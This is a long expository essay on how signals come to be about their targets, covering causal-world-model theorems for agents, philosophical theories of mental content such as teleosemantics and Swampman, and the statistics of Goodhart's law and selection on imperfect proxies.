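Experiments like these show what particular networks learned, but Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt tried to prove what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned. Their 2024 paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, is about agents that keep making good decisions after their environment changes.

Suppose an agent has to decide which hire cars need petrol. If somebody has bent every needle to "full", the agent should ignore the gauges. If somebody has filled every tank, the gauges will also read "full", but the agent should leave the cars alone. Knowing only how often needle positions and fuel levels go together isn't enough to get both cases right. To do that, the agent must respond as if fuel moves the needle and not the other way round.

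Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, we can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its payoff from its decisions alone. To do this, we mix two changes in varying proportions and note where the agent's decision switches, which lets us calculate a probability. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

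The proof requires that the agent know which change has occurred, that the changes cover a wide range of interventions, and that different changes sometimes call for different decisions. It also requires that the agent's decision not alter the other variables that determine its payoff. This excludes many ordinary tasks, including any in which the agent acts several times and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

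In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proved a related theorem for agents that do act repeatedly. The theorem requires that the agent can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent can choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times in 100 attempts or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than" if k is 10 and "at most" if k is 50, and it switches when k is close to 30. Someone who offers the agent this choice for enough values of k can therefore estimate the door's probability. The model recovered this way is more accurate when the agent can handle longer sequences of steps and fails less often. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only immediate goals.

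This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it observes the state fully. The theorem therefore concerns knowledge of how the world changes. It doesn't establish that an agent will track a state it can't see, which is the kind of state a proxy is used to track.

In both theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. An agent that looked up the right action for every situation and goal in a huge table would qualify, even if nothing inside it resembled a model or used one to plan. To find out whether a particular network represents its environment in a usable form, researchers still have to look at its activations, as Shai and his colleagues did.

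## What makes a signal about one thing rather than another

A fuel gauge's needle carries information about the fuel in the tank, but also about the height of a float, the current in a wire and the slope of the road. Most people would say the needle is only about the fuel, and that it is wrong if it points to "full" when the tank is empty. Under Dretske's definition, however, information cannot be false. A signal's *content* is what it represents as being so. A theory of content therefore has to pick out one of the many things a signal correlates with, and it has to allow for mistakes.

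The philosopher Paul Grice separated *natural* from *non-natural* meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots naturally mean that she has measles. If she turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant that she did. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has non-natural meaning, which stays the same whether or not she has measles. On Grice's account, roughly, a speaker means something by a sentence if they intend it to affect listeners by getting them to recognise that intention. But intentions have content too, and Grice didn't explain how they get it. Later theories try to explain content without relying on anything that already has content.

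### A rock, a recorder and a sunken map

The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint looked for a physical difference between things that are gaining knowledge of their surroundings and things that aren't. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) lists the definitions he tried and gives a counterexample to each. His subject is knowledge rather than content, but the counterexamples show that correlation does little to settle whether something has knowledge or what a signal is about.

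Gaining knowledge takes more than gaining mutual information. Light that bounces off the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and disturbs its electrons in ways that depend on what is happening below. The rock builds up an enormous amount of information about human affairs without knowing anything about them.

A stricter definition counts only information in a form like a computer's ones and zeros, which change in predictable ways whatever the individual atoms are doing. This excludes the rock, but it also implies that a computer that merely records everything it observes gains more knowledge than a person who forgets the details and works out how things behave.

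Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore proposes measuring knowledge by how much a last-moment change to the environment hurts performance. One self-driving go-kart films the track and plans each turn. If somebody could swap a right turn for a left turn just before the go-kart reached it, the go-kart would handle the left turn worse than if it had been approaching one all along. Another go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to this one, even if it records data from many sensors on the way. The measure correctly attributes knowledge of the track to the first go-kart but not to the second.

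Defining knowledge by the actions that depend on it gives the wrong answer when a ship's crew maps a coastline accurately but the ship sinks before anybody uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition nobody on board gained any knowledge. One reader saw no problem, since the crew had gained information and then lost it. Flint replied that this is the natural description, but that the definition implies there was never any knowledge to lose. The question also mattered to him in practice, because if a robot vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, he would want to find out before it acted on the model.

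Suppose a ship's crew drew each line of a map to match a coast, but the map sank before anyone used it. It can still count as a map of that coast if what a signal is about depends on how the signal was produced, but not if it depends only on how the signal is used now.

### Why "dog" doesn't mean "dog or fox"

On a simple causal theory, a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state, and so can a drug or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" If the state is about whatever causes it, then it means "dog or fox or drug or question", and a person who takes a fox for a dog hasn't made a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. A causal theorist also has to explain why the state is about the dog and not the image on the retina, since the dog affects the brain only through that image. This is the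 related *problem of distal content*.

In 1981 Dretske tried to solve the disjunction problem with a learning period. A teacher trains a child to respond to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. When training ends, the content of the child's brain state is settled, and any later response to a fox is an error.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a fox seen in poor light on the last day of training would have triggered the same brain state, so it seems just as correct to say that the child learned to recognise "dogs or foxes". One could reply that the teacher meant dogs, but that explains the content of the child's state by the content of the teacher's. The fox objection seems decisive against training as such, because any finite set of lessons fits more than one rule.

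Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. When a signal correlates with two things, its function can determine which one it represents. The height of a column of mercury can depend on both temperature and air pressure, and which one it measures depends on what the instrument is for.

Dretske himself found a difficulty with this idea. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can kill them by leading them upwards. The tiny magnets' signal is then wrong if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

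In 1986 Dretske replied that only animals that can keep learning new ways to detect something have determinate content. No fixed list of nearby causes, such as "a magnetic pull or dim light", would then cover everything the state might come to respond to. Barry Loewer answered that learning stops at death, so the list is then complete, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Dretske's requirement also seems to deny content to any innate sense.

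### Fodor's one-way dependence

Fodor's own solution doesn't use learning or functions. On his theory, a brain state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, and is not just a matter of what came first.

Foxes trigger the state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on triggering it after people learned to recognise foxes. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate earlier. That doesn't make their salivation a thought about food.

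The theory handles some of a fuel gauge's errors well. A steep hill can push the needle to "full" by tipping petrol towards the float. If petrol didn't affect the needle, the hill wouldn't either, but an engineer could redesign the tank so that petrol still affected the needle and hills didn't. A short circuit could also push the needle to "full", and it would do so even if petrol had no effect. This breaks the second condition, so on this theory the gauge isn't about fuel. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the same objection about brains. A drug or a well-placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, so it could trigger the one that is supposed to be about dogs even if dogs didn't.

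Another problem is that, by Fodor's conditions, the gauge would be about the float rather than the fuel. If the float couldn't move the needle, petrol couldn't either, but if petrol stopped lifting the float, the float could still move the needle. A brain state that responds to dogs can be triggered by sight or sound, so no single link is the one all the others depend on, and the theory may give the state no content at all.

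Critics also ask why foxes' ability to cause a brain state should depend on dogs' ability to cause it. The obvious answer, that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, is circular, because the dependence was supposed to explain why the state means "dog".

### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to what happens after a signal is produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, in her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. To find a signal's content, we look at past occasions when responding to signals of that type helped consumers enough for the practice to continue. The content is whatever those signals had to correspond to for the response to help in the usual way.

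When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers when there was danger and otherwise only wasted their energy, so a slap means that there is danger at that place and time. The length and direction of one part of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so the same rule gives the content of dances that no bee has performed before.

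On this theory, a signal can mean something that is usually false. Shea and colleagues give the example of a vervet monkey's alarm call, which means "Snake!" if running for cover has been useful when there were snakes, even if most calls are false alarms. The theory also offers an answer to the problem of distal content, which is why a signal is about an object rather than the object's effect on the senses. Frogs have benefited from catching food, not from images on their retinas, so the signal that makes a frog snap is about food.

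However, frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to catch food, and nobody thinks the signal is about those. Defenders of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions that don't normally hold without the signal. This excludes oxygen and gravity, but it doesn't obviously exclude the light reflecting off the prey, which the frog also needs to catch its food.

Shea and colleagues turn a similar idea into a measure for signalling games, which they call *functional content*. A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that a selection process maintains. Each player's baseline is what they would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and did the best it could without them. A state belongs to a signal's functional content if the sender sometimes sends the signal in that state and both players then do better than their baselines.

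Suppose that 10% of tanks are empty, and that a mechanic lights a red lamp for every empty tank and for the fifth of full tanks that look empty to him. The driver refuels when the lamp is red. The mechanic and the driver each get 5 points if the driver refuels an empty tank, 1 point if the driver sets off with a full one, and nothing otherwise. A driver who ignored the lamp would do best by always setting off, which would earn 0.9 points on average.

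| State | Probability when the lamp is red | Points for refuelling | Share of red's functional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 36% | 5 | 1 |
| Full | 64% | 0 | 0 |

Most tanks with a red lamp are full, but red still means "empty" because the empty ones are the only reason it is worth responding to red. This also offers an answer to the disjunction problem. A signal means "A or B" only if both A and B help to sustain its use. If the vervets' call has mostly helped against snakes but sometimes against wild dogs, its functional content includes both, to different degrees.

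For signals in a stable system, functional content is a clear improvement on correlation. It is less helpful for new signals, or signals whose users are still adjusting to each other, because functional content doesn't exist until there is an equilibrium. These signals still carry information, which is why Shea and colleagues keep both informational and functional content.

### The frog's proxy for food

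A frog will snap at anything suitably small, dark and moving. These features are the frog's proxy for food, and philosophers disagree about whether the signal in its brain is about the proxy or the food. If the frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past, Millikan's theory implies that the frog has made a mistake.

Karen Neander's theory implies that a frog hasn't made a mistake when it snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't food. She holds that a sensory signal represents what natural selection favoured the sensory system for responding to. Nothing in the frog's visual system responds to nutritional value, so selection can only have favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, which were food often enough for the response to be useful. Neander's theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or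 even its own legs, which aren't small, dark, moving things.

Karen Neander explains why a signal is about a distant object, rather than the light that reaches the eye, by asking which response was a means to the other. Frogs evolved to respond to patterns of light because this was a way to respond to small, dark, moving objects. They did not evolve to respond to the objects as a way to respond to the light, so on her account the signal is about the objects.

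Neander also objects that Millikan's method makes contents too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped a frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow nearby, so by her method the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no cues about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing signals about them. Her reply seems right, but it moves her theory closer to Neander's, since both now limit content to what the producer of the signal could detect.

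Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the same dispute. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state can represent something other than its cause, since otherwise no animal could represent food as nourishing.

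Others have proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food" or "fly", or that its meaning is less definite than either. Bergman defends the last view and compares the signal to a vague word. He thinks this vagueness would explain why philosophers can't agree on what the signal means.

The main answers suit different purposes. Neander's is better for predicting what the frog will do and explaining how its vision works. Millikan's is better for explaining why frogs have the signal, and it describes what goes wrong when pellets replace flies. The same applies to other proxies. An exam mark depends on the written answers, whatever the student understands, but schools keep exams because the answers usually reflect understanding.

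### Which correlations help a system survive?

In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a measure that separates useful information from the rest without looking at a system's history. They start with the mutual information between a system, such as an animal, and its environment. They imagine scrambling some of the correlations between them and calculate how this would affect the animal's survival. They measure survival using entropy, because a living animal stays within a narrow range of states, while a dead one decays into any of a vast number of states. *Semantic information* is the smallest amount of mutual information that would keep the animal's survival prospects as good as they were.

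Suppose a bird remembers which of four trees has fruit (2 bits) and which of two colours the last sunset was (1 bit), with every possibility equally likely. If we scrambled its memory of the trees, it would go to the wrong tree three times in four and might starve. Scrambling its memory of the sunset wouldn't affect its survival, so only the 2 bits about the trees are semantic information.

This measure correctly finds no semantic information in Flint's rock, which would last just as long if its electrons had no correlation with human affairs. It does less well with the sunken map. If the ship was going to sink whatever the crew knew, scrambling the map changes nothing, so by this measure the map contains no semantic information. The measure also doesn't apply directly to a fuel gauge, since the gauge doesn't need petrol to survive. At most it could apply to the driver and gauge together,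 on a journey where running out of petrol would be fatal.

### What a map was optimised to reflect

*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories, including Millikan's and Neander's, in which a signal's content depends on what the signal was selected or optimised to do. In *Teleosemantics!*, the AI researcher Abram Demski defends a broad version that makes no special reference to biology. On his account, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

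This explains why a map is about a coast and not the reverse, even though the mutual information between them is symmetric. The crew could have made the two match by changing either one, but they changed the map. Similarly, a shopkeeper's stock list is about the shelves if the shopkeeper corrects the list whenever the two differ. If the shopkeeper instead fills the shelves to match the list, the list is a plan rather than a record.

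Demski contrasts this with the view that a map is about whatever it fits best. A map can fit something well by accident, or fit its own subject badly. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong mental map of their surroundings. It is still a map of their surroundings, because that is what they have been trying to map accurately. The meaning of one part of a map also doesn't depend on the rest, so a love letter in the margin of a map of a coast needn't be about the coast.

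Flint worries that this kind of account just moves the problem. To find out what someone optimised the word "thermodynamics" to refer to, we may have to look at the goals in that person's mind. Those goals have content too, so we would need to look at whatever shaped them, and so on. The natural reply is that the series ends with a process that has no mind. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski says that we can trace the purposes we see around us back to biological evolution, although he doesn't think a theory of meaning has to require this.

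Signals often serve several purposes at once, which is a harder problem for Demski's account. A teacher who adds a few marks to encourage a weak student chooses the grade partly to reflect what the student knows and partly to motivate them. Even honest people leave out details to make their views easier to follow. Demski therefore gives up on a single meaning and distinguishes between the information a statement carries, what the speaker is trying to represent accurately, what the speaker wants the audience to believe, and what the community uses the words for. If someone tells a friend "your hair is a mess", the words may accurately describe the friend's hair even if the friend correctly concludes that the speaker is annoyed.

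On Demski's account, an agent's statements have no meaning of their own if the agent never optimises for accuracy. He doubts that this rules out meaning for an agent that chooses every statement for its consequences, because an agent with other goals can still aim for accuracy when accuracy helps, as people do when they pool what they know. He would like a more detailed account of how this works. Without one, the theory is best supported for signals with a single main use, such as a fuel gauge's reading.

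### Swampman

In a thought experiment published in 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance in a swamp and forming an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped Swampman's brain, so most teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs and that his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this hard to accept.

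Dretske replied by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel level. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we intuitively think it is. Dretske argues that our intuition about Swampman may be wrong too.

Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could imagine water made of something else, but they would have been wrong to think it possible. In the same way, we may be wrong to think that Swampman could have beliefs. David Papineau makes a weaker claim, that teleosemantics describes what content is only in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics reply that a theory of what content is can't allow it to be something else in other possible worlds.

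Another approach is to ignore history. Bence Nanay says that a trait's function is, roughly, whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, and accurate beliefs are as useful to Swampman as to anyone else. Demski considers a similar option, on which something counts as optimised if the hypothesis that it was optimised predicts its features well, whatever its origin. The drawback is that gas somewhere in the universe will occasionally spell out "1+1=2", which on this view would mean that one plus one is two. In a comment, James Diacoumis suggests that the cases differ because Swampman, unlike the gas, has systems that produce signals and systems that use them.

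Demski also points out that Swampman's brain would start to correct his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so even a historical theory could soon give them content. This seems the best reply for theories that count learning as a source of functions, because it limits the strange result to a short time after the accident. It isn't available to a theory that relies on evolution alone. The frog is a more serious problem than Swampman for ordinary proxies, because gauges and exams have histories but still respond to something other than their targets.

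### Do language models' words mean anything?

Demski's account gives different answers for a language model's words and for its internal states. A community keeps the meanings of its words stable by correcting people who misuse them. If Demski called a hose a "wire", this correction would outweigh his attempt to change the word's meaning, and "wire" still wouldn't mean "hose". By the same reasoning, when a language model writes "Paris is in France", the words mean what they would mean in a newspaper, whatever is going on inside the model.

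The model's internal states would have to get their content from training. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a chain of optimisation in which evolution optimised people, people optimised the training algorithm, and the algorithm optimised the model. This chain makes it possible for the model's states to have content, but we can't tell from it what the content is.

The small networks that Shai and his colleagues trained are a relatively easy case. Activations that matched the probabilities of the hidden states led to better predictions, and training favoured them for that reason. On a teleosemantic theory, the activations can therefore count as being about the hidden states, which is a stronger claim than that someone could read those probabilities off them.

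A model trained to predict human writing raises the same question as the frog. A state that helps it complete sentences about Paris might be about the city or about what people write about the city. The two match as long as the writers are accurate. Where many writers repeat the same mistake, training rewards the model for predicting the mistake, which suggests that training optimised the state to reflect the writing. Further training that rewards correct answers would favour states that reflect the facts, but only as far as whoever gives the rewards can tell which answers are correct.

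## Selecting the highest scores on an imperfect proxy

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by controlling the growth of the money supply. Each country, including Britain, tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed as "Goodhart's Law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

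Goodhart meant his law as a joke, and the British government still published targets for the money supply the following year. But the law spread to other fields, often in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart gives two reasons for the collapse. People change their behaviour when the authorities change their methods of control, as the economist Robert Lucas argued more formally at about the same time. Officials who have set a target also want to show that they have met it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of their time, rather than accidental ones.

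Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the four mechanisms behind the law more fully. In the *regressional* one, choosing cases by a proxy also selects for error. In the *extremal* one, extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship fails, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the *causal* one, someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and changes its relationship with the target. The *adversarial* one involves other people with their own goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional mechanism isn't what Goodhart meant, because an imperfect measure that stays equally imperfect hasn't collapsed. It also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. Steele's description supports the first objection, since ordinary noise doesn't depend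 on institutions.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, like the customer's choice of the hire car with the highest gauge reading.

### The best of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 students sit a physics exam, and the school decides afterwards to give a prize to the one with the highest mark. Each mark, U, is the sum of the student's understanding, V, and an independent error. V and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

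The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Each mark is the sum of two standard normal quantities, understanding and error, so marks have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winning mark therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Understanding and error have the same distribution and contribute to the mark in the same way, so the winner's understanding averages half of that, or about 2.3.

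On a second exam, the winner's error would average 0, so the new mark would average 2.3, half the old one. This is regression to the mean, and it happens without any change in the student.

For normal distributions with an average of 0, the general formula is

average of V given U = ρ² × U

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. Here ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5. As *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out, stronger selection increases the real gain and the wasted part in fixed proportion. If the school chose from a million students instead of 1,000, the winning mark would average 6.9 and the winner's understanding 3.4.

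The prize still goes to a student who understands more physics than about 99% of the others. The student with the best understanding would average 3.2, but the school can't identify that student from the marks. If the marks are the only information it has, the student with the highest mark is the best choice.

### The optimiser's curse

Every mark in this example is unbiased, since each student's errors would average 0 over many exams. Yet the winning mark is too high by 2.3 on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

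The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler with three options, all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some other figures in their paper, but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. With two options of equal value and errors with the same standard deviation as before, the expected disappointment is 0.56. If one option is worth 3 more than the other, it falls to 0.06, because the better option nearly always has the higher estimate, whatever its error.

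Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayes' rule before comparing them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the exam example, this means shrinking each mark towards the average of 0 by multiplying it by

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

where Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The multiplier is ½, so a mark of 4.6 becomes an estimate of 2.3. This removes the expected disappointment, but the same student wins, because halving every mark leaves the order unchanged.

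Shrinking can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose Ann scores 4 on a short quiz with an error variance of 3, and Ben scores 2 on a long exam with an error variance of ⅓. Ann's multiplier is ¼ and Ben's is ¾, so Ben's adjusted score of 1.5 beats Ann's 1. Shrinking can also change a choice between the apparent winner and an alternative of known value. An investor shouldn't give up a guaranteed return of 3 for a project whose estimated return of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3.

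### Why the shape of the error matters

Now suppose that clerical slips add 10 to the mark of one student in a hundred, regardless of understanding. The winner will almost certainly be the highest-scoring of the ten or so students affected, and the winner's understanding will average about 1.1 instead of 2.3. If the slips also vary enormously in size, the student with the largest slip will usually win, and the winner's understanding will be close to average.

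The distribution of such slips is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Formally, the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, such as e⁻ˣ or e^(−x/100). Errors that follow a bell curve are *light-tailed*.

A mark of 10 could come from an understanding of 5 and an error of 5, or from an understanding of 0 and an error of 10. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the first is about 72 billion times as likely, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. If understanding still follows a bell curve but large errors of size x become rarer only in proportion to 1/x⁴, the second is about 17,000 times as likely. The best estimate of the student's understanding is then about 0.4, so a school that halved every mark would still greatly overestimate it, at 5.

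In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assumed that the proxy's errors are independent of the target, kept only the cases with the highest scores, and worked out what happens as the selection gets stricter.

In two of their cases, the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 before selection. The table gives an example of each and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.15 for comparison. The exponential and power-law errors both average 0.15, and the probability that the power-law error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1.

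| Score needed for selection | Average target, normal error | Average target, exponential error | Average target, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The columns differ because the error distribution determines how quickly a higher threshold removes good and bad cases. If the threshold rises from 5 to 6, a case with a target of 1 needs an error of 5 instead of 4, and a case with a target of 0 needs an error of 6 instead of 5. With the power-law error, 51% of the selected cases with a target of 1 remain selected, compared with 58% of those with a target of 0, so stricter selection removes good cases faster than bad ones. With the exponential error, the same fraction remains selected at every level of the target, so the mix stays the same. With the normal error, stricter selection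 removes bad cases much faster than good ones.

With power-law errors, the correlation between score and target among the selected cases can become negative. At a threshold of 5, selected cases with a target of 0 have an average score of 7.5, while those with a target of 1 average 7. Cases with the lower target need larger errors to reach the threshold, and the larger the power-law error needed, the further the score exceeds the threshold on average.

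El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest from this that it can be counterproductive to select less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases. This limit is 14% for a correlation of 0.99 and about half for 0.9. The formula seems too cautious as a general rule. In the power-law example, it gives a limit of 30%, but the average target value keeps rising until the selection reaches roughly the top 8%. In the exam example, the formula would rule out selection altogether, although choosing the top student works well.

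*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mainly studies training with a penalty on KL divergence, but it also proves two general theorems about selection when the error is independent of the target. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target among the selected cases eventually returns to its average among all cases as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target among the selected cases rises without limit.

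El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for a log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, suggest that the average target may rise, fall and then rise again. The first theorem implies that any second rise must be temporary, because the average eventually returns to 0.5.

The harm from a heavy-tailed error depends on the target's tail, and is small if that tail is even heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among selected cases approaches 1, so an extreme score usually means an extreme target value.

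The return to average only wastes the effort of selecting, although Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic". If the error is independent of the target, a case with a higher target is at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a lower target. Selection can therefore bring the average target below what a random choice would give only if the error depends on the target.

### When the error depends on the target

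In practice, a proxy's errors often do depend on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The proxy was the user's predicted satisfaction, but the prediction underestimated how far the user's tastes would shift towards whatever the algorithm showed them. Predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction (61,099) had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

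Selecting the highest scores can lower the average target even when errors average 0 and have the same variance at every level of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the average target falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their example, worse cases have errors with heavier tails, so the highest scores come from the worst cases.

Light tails aren't enough either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals the target when the target is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from inside the range, so as the score rises, the average target approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) This resembles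 the extremal mechanism, since a score of 2 is quite likely to be exactly right, while a score of 10 almost certainly includes a large error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, try to deal with dependence more systematically. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- There is *no Goodhart effect* if the proxy stays correlated with the target among the selected cases and the target approaches its maximum.
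- The effect is *benign* if the correlation falls to zero but the target still approaches its maximum.
- It is *weak* if the average target stays below some level short of the maximum.
- It is *strong* if the average target falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the selected cases. Under the newer definitions, both the exponential and power-law columns in the table show weak effects.

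### A falling correlation with a rising target

Majka and El-Mhamdi's first result is for a target and an error that jointly follow a bell curve. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a high threshold m,

average of V given U > m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

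correlation of U and V given U > m ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

The threshold multiplies the first expression and divides the second, so in this benign form, the average target goes up and the correlation falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The formulas require only that a + c is positive, which means that proxy and target were positively correlated before selection.

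The exam, with a = b = 1 and c = 0, gives these figures for a large population of students:

| Students selected | Average mark | Average understanding | Correlation among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls because the selected students' marks are all just above the threshold and so hardly differ, while their understanding still varies because students with the same mark had different errors. Marks are still useful for choosing prizewinners, since the winners' average understanding would drop to 0 if the school gave its prizes at random. A school that looked only at its prizewinners might wrongly conclude that marks had stopped measuring understanding. A falling correlation among selected cases is therefore not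 evidence of harm by itself. To tell whether selection is doing harm, the school would need to know whether the winners' average understanding rises or falls as it selects more strictly.

This also bears on the objection to the regressional mechanism. The marks have become a worse measure for ranking prizewinners, as in Strathern's wording, but they work as well as ever for choosing students from the whole population.

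Dependence between the target and the error changes how much of a high score reflects the target, but not the overall pattern. Suppose the target's variance is 1 and the error's is 0.5. If the two are independent, the average target is about 67% of a high threshold. With a covariance of 0.4 this falls to 61%, because high scorers also tend to have errors in their favour. With a covariance of −0.4 it rises to 86%. The best students then tend to get exam marks below their true level, so a student who still gets a very high mark is probably better than one with the same mark would be if errors were independent.

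### How a proxy can select the worst cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi's second result combines a light-tailed target with a heavy-tailed error. The target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error follows a power law, and its size depends on the target in a particular way. In one version, the probability that the error exceeds x (for any x above 1) is

P(error > x | V) = e^(−V(x² − 1))

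The smaller V is, the more slowly this probability falls as x increases, so large errors mostly occur in cases with targets near 0. Across all cases, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², which is heavy-tailed. A very high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from a large target. Among cases scoring above a high threshold m, the average target is about 1/m². At a threshold of 20 it is 0.0025, and it falls towards the minimum as the threshold rises, which makes this an example of the strong form.

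The result depends heavily on this link between error and target, which is called a *coupling*. We can keep the distribution of the target and the distribution of the error exactly as they are, and change only which errors go with which targets:

| Coupling | Average target at a threshold of 20 | As the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Largest errors tend to go with the smallest targets (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | 0.0025 | Falls to 0 |
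| Errors independent of targets | 1.1 | Returns to 1 |
| Largest errors always go with the largest targets | 6.4 | Rises without limit |

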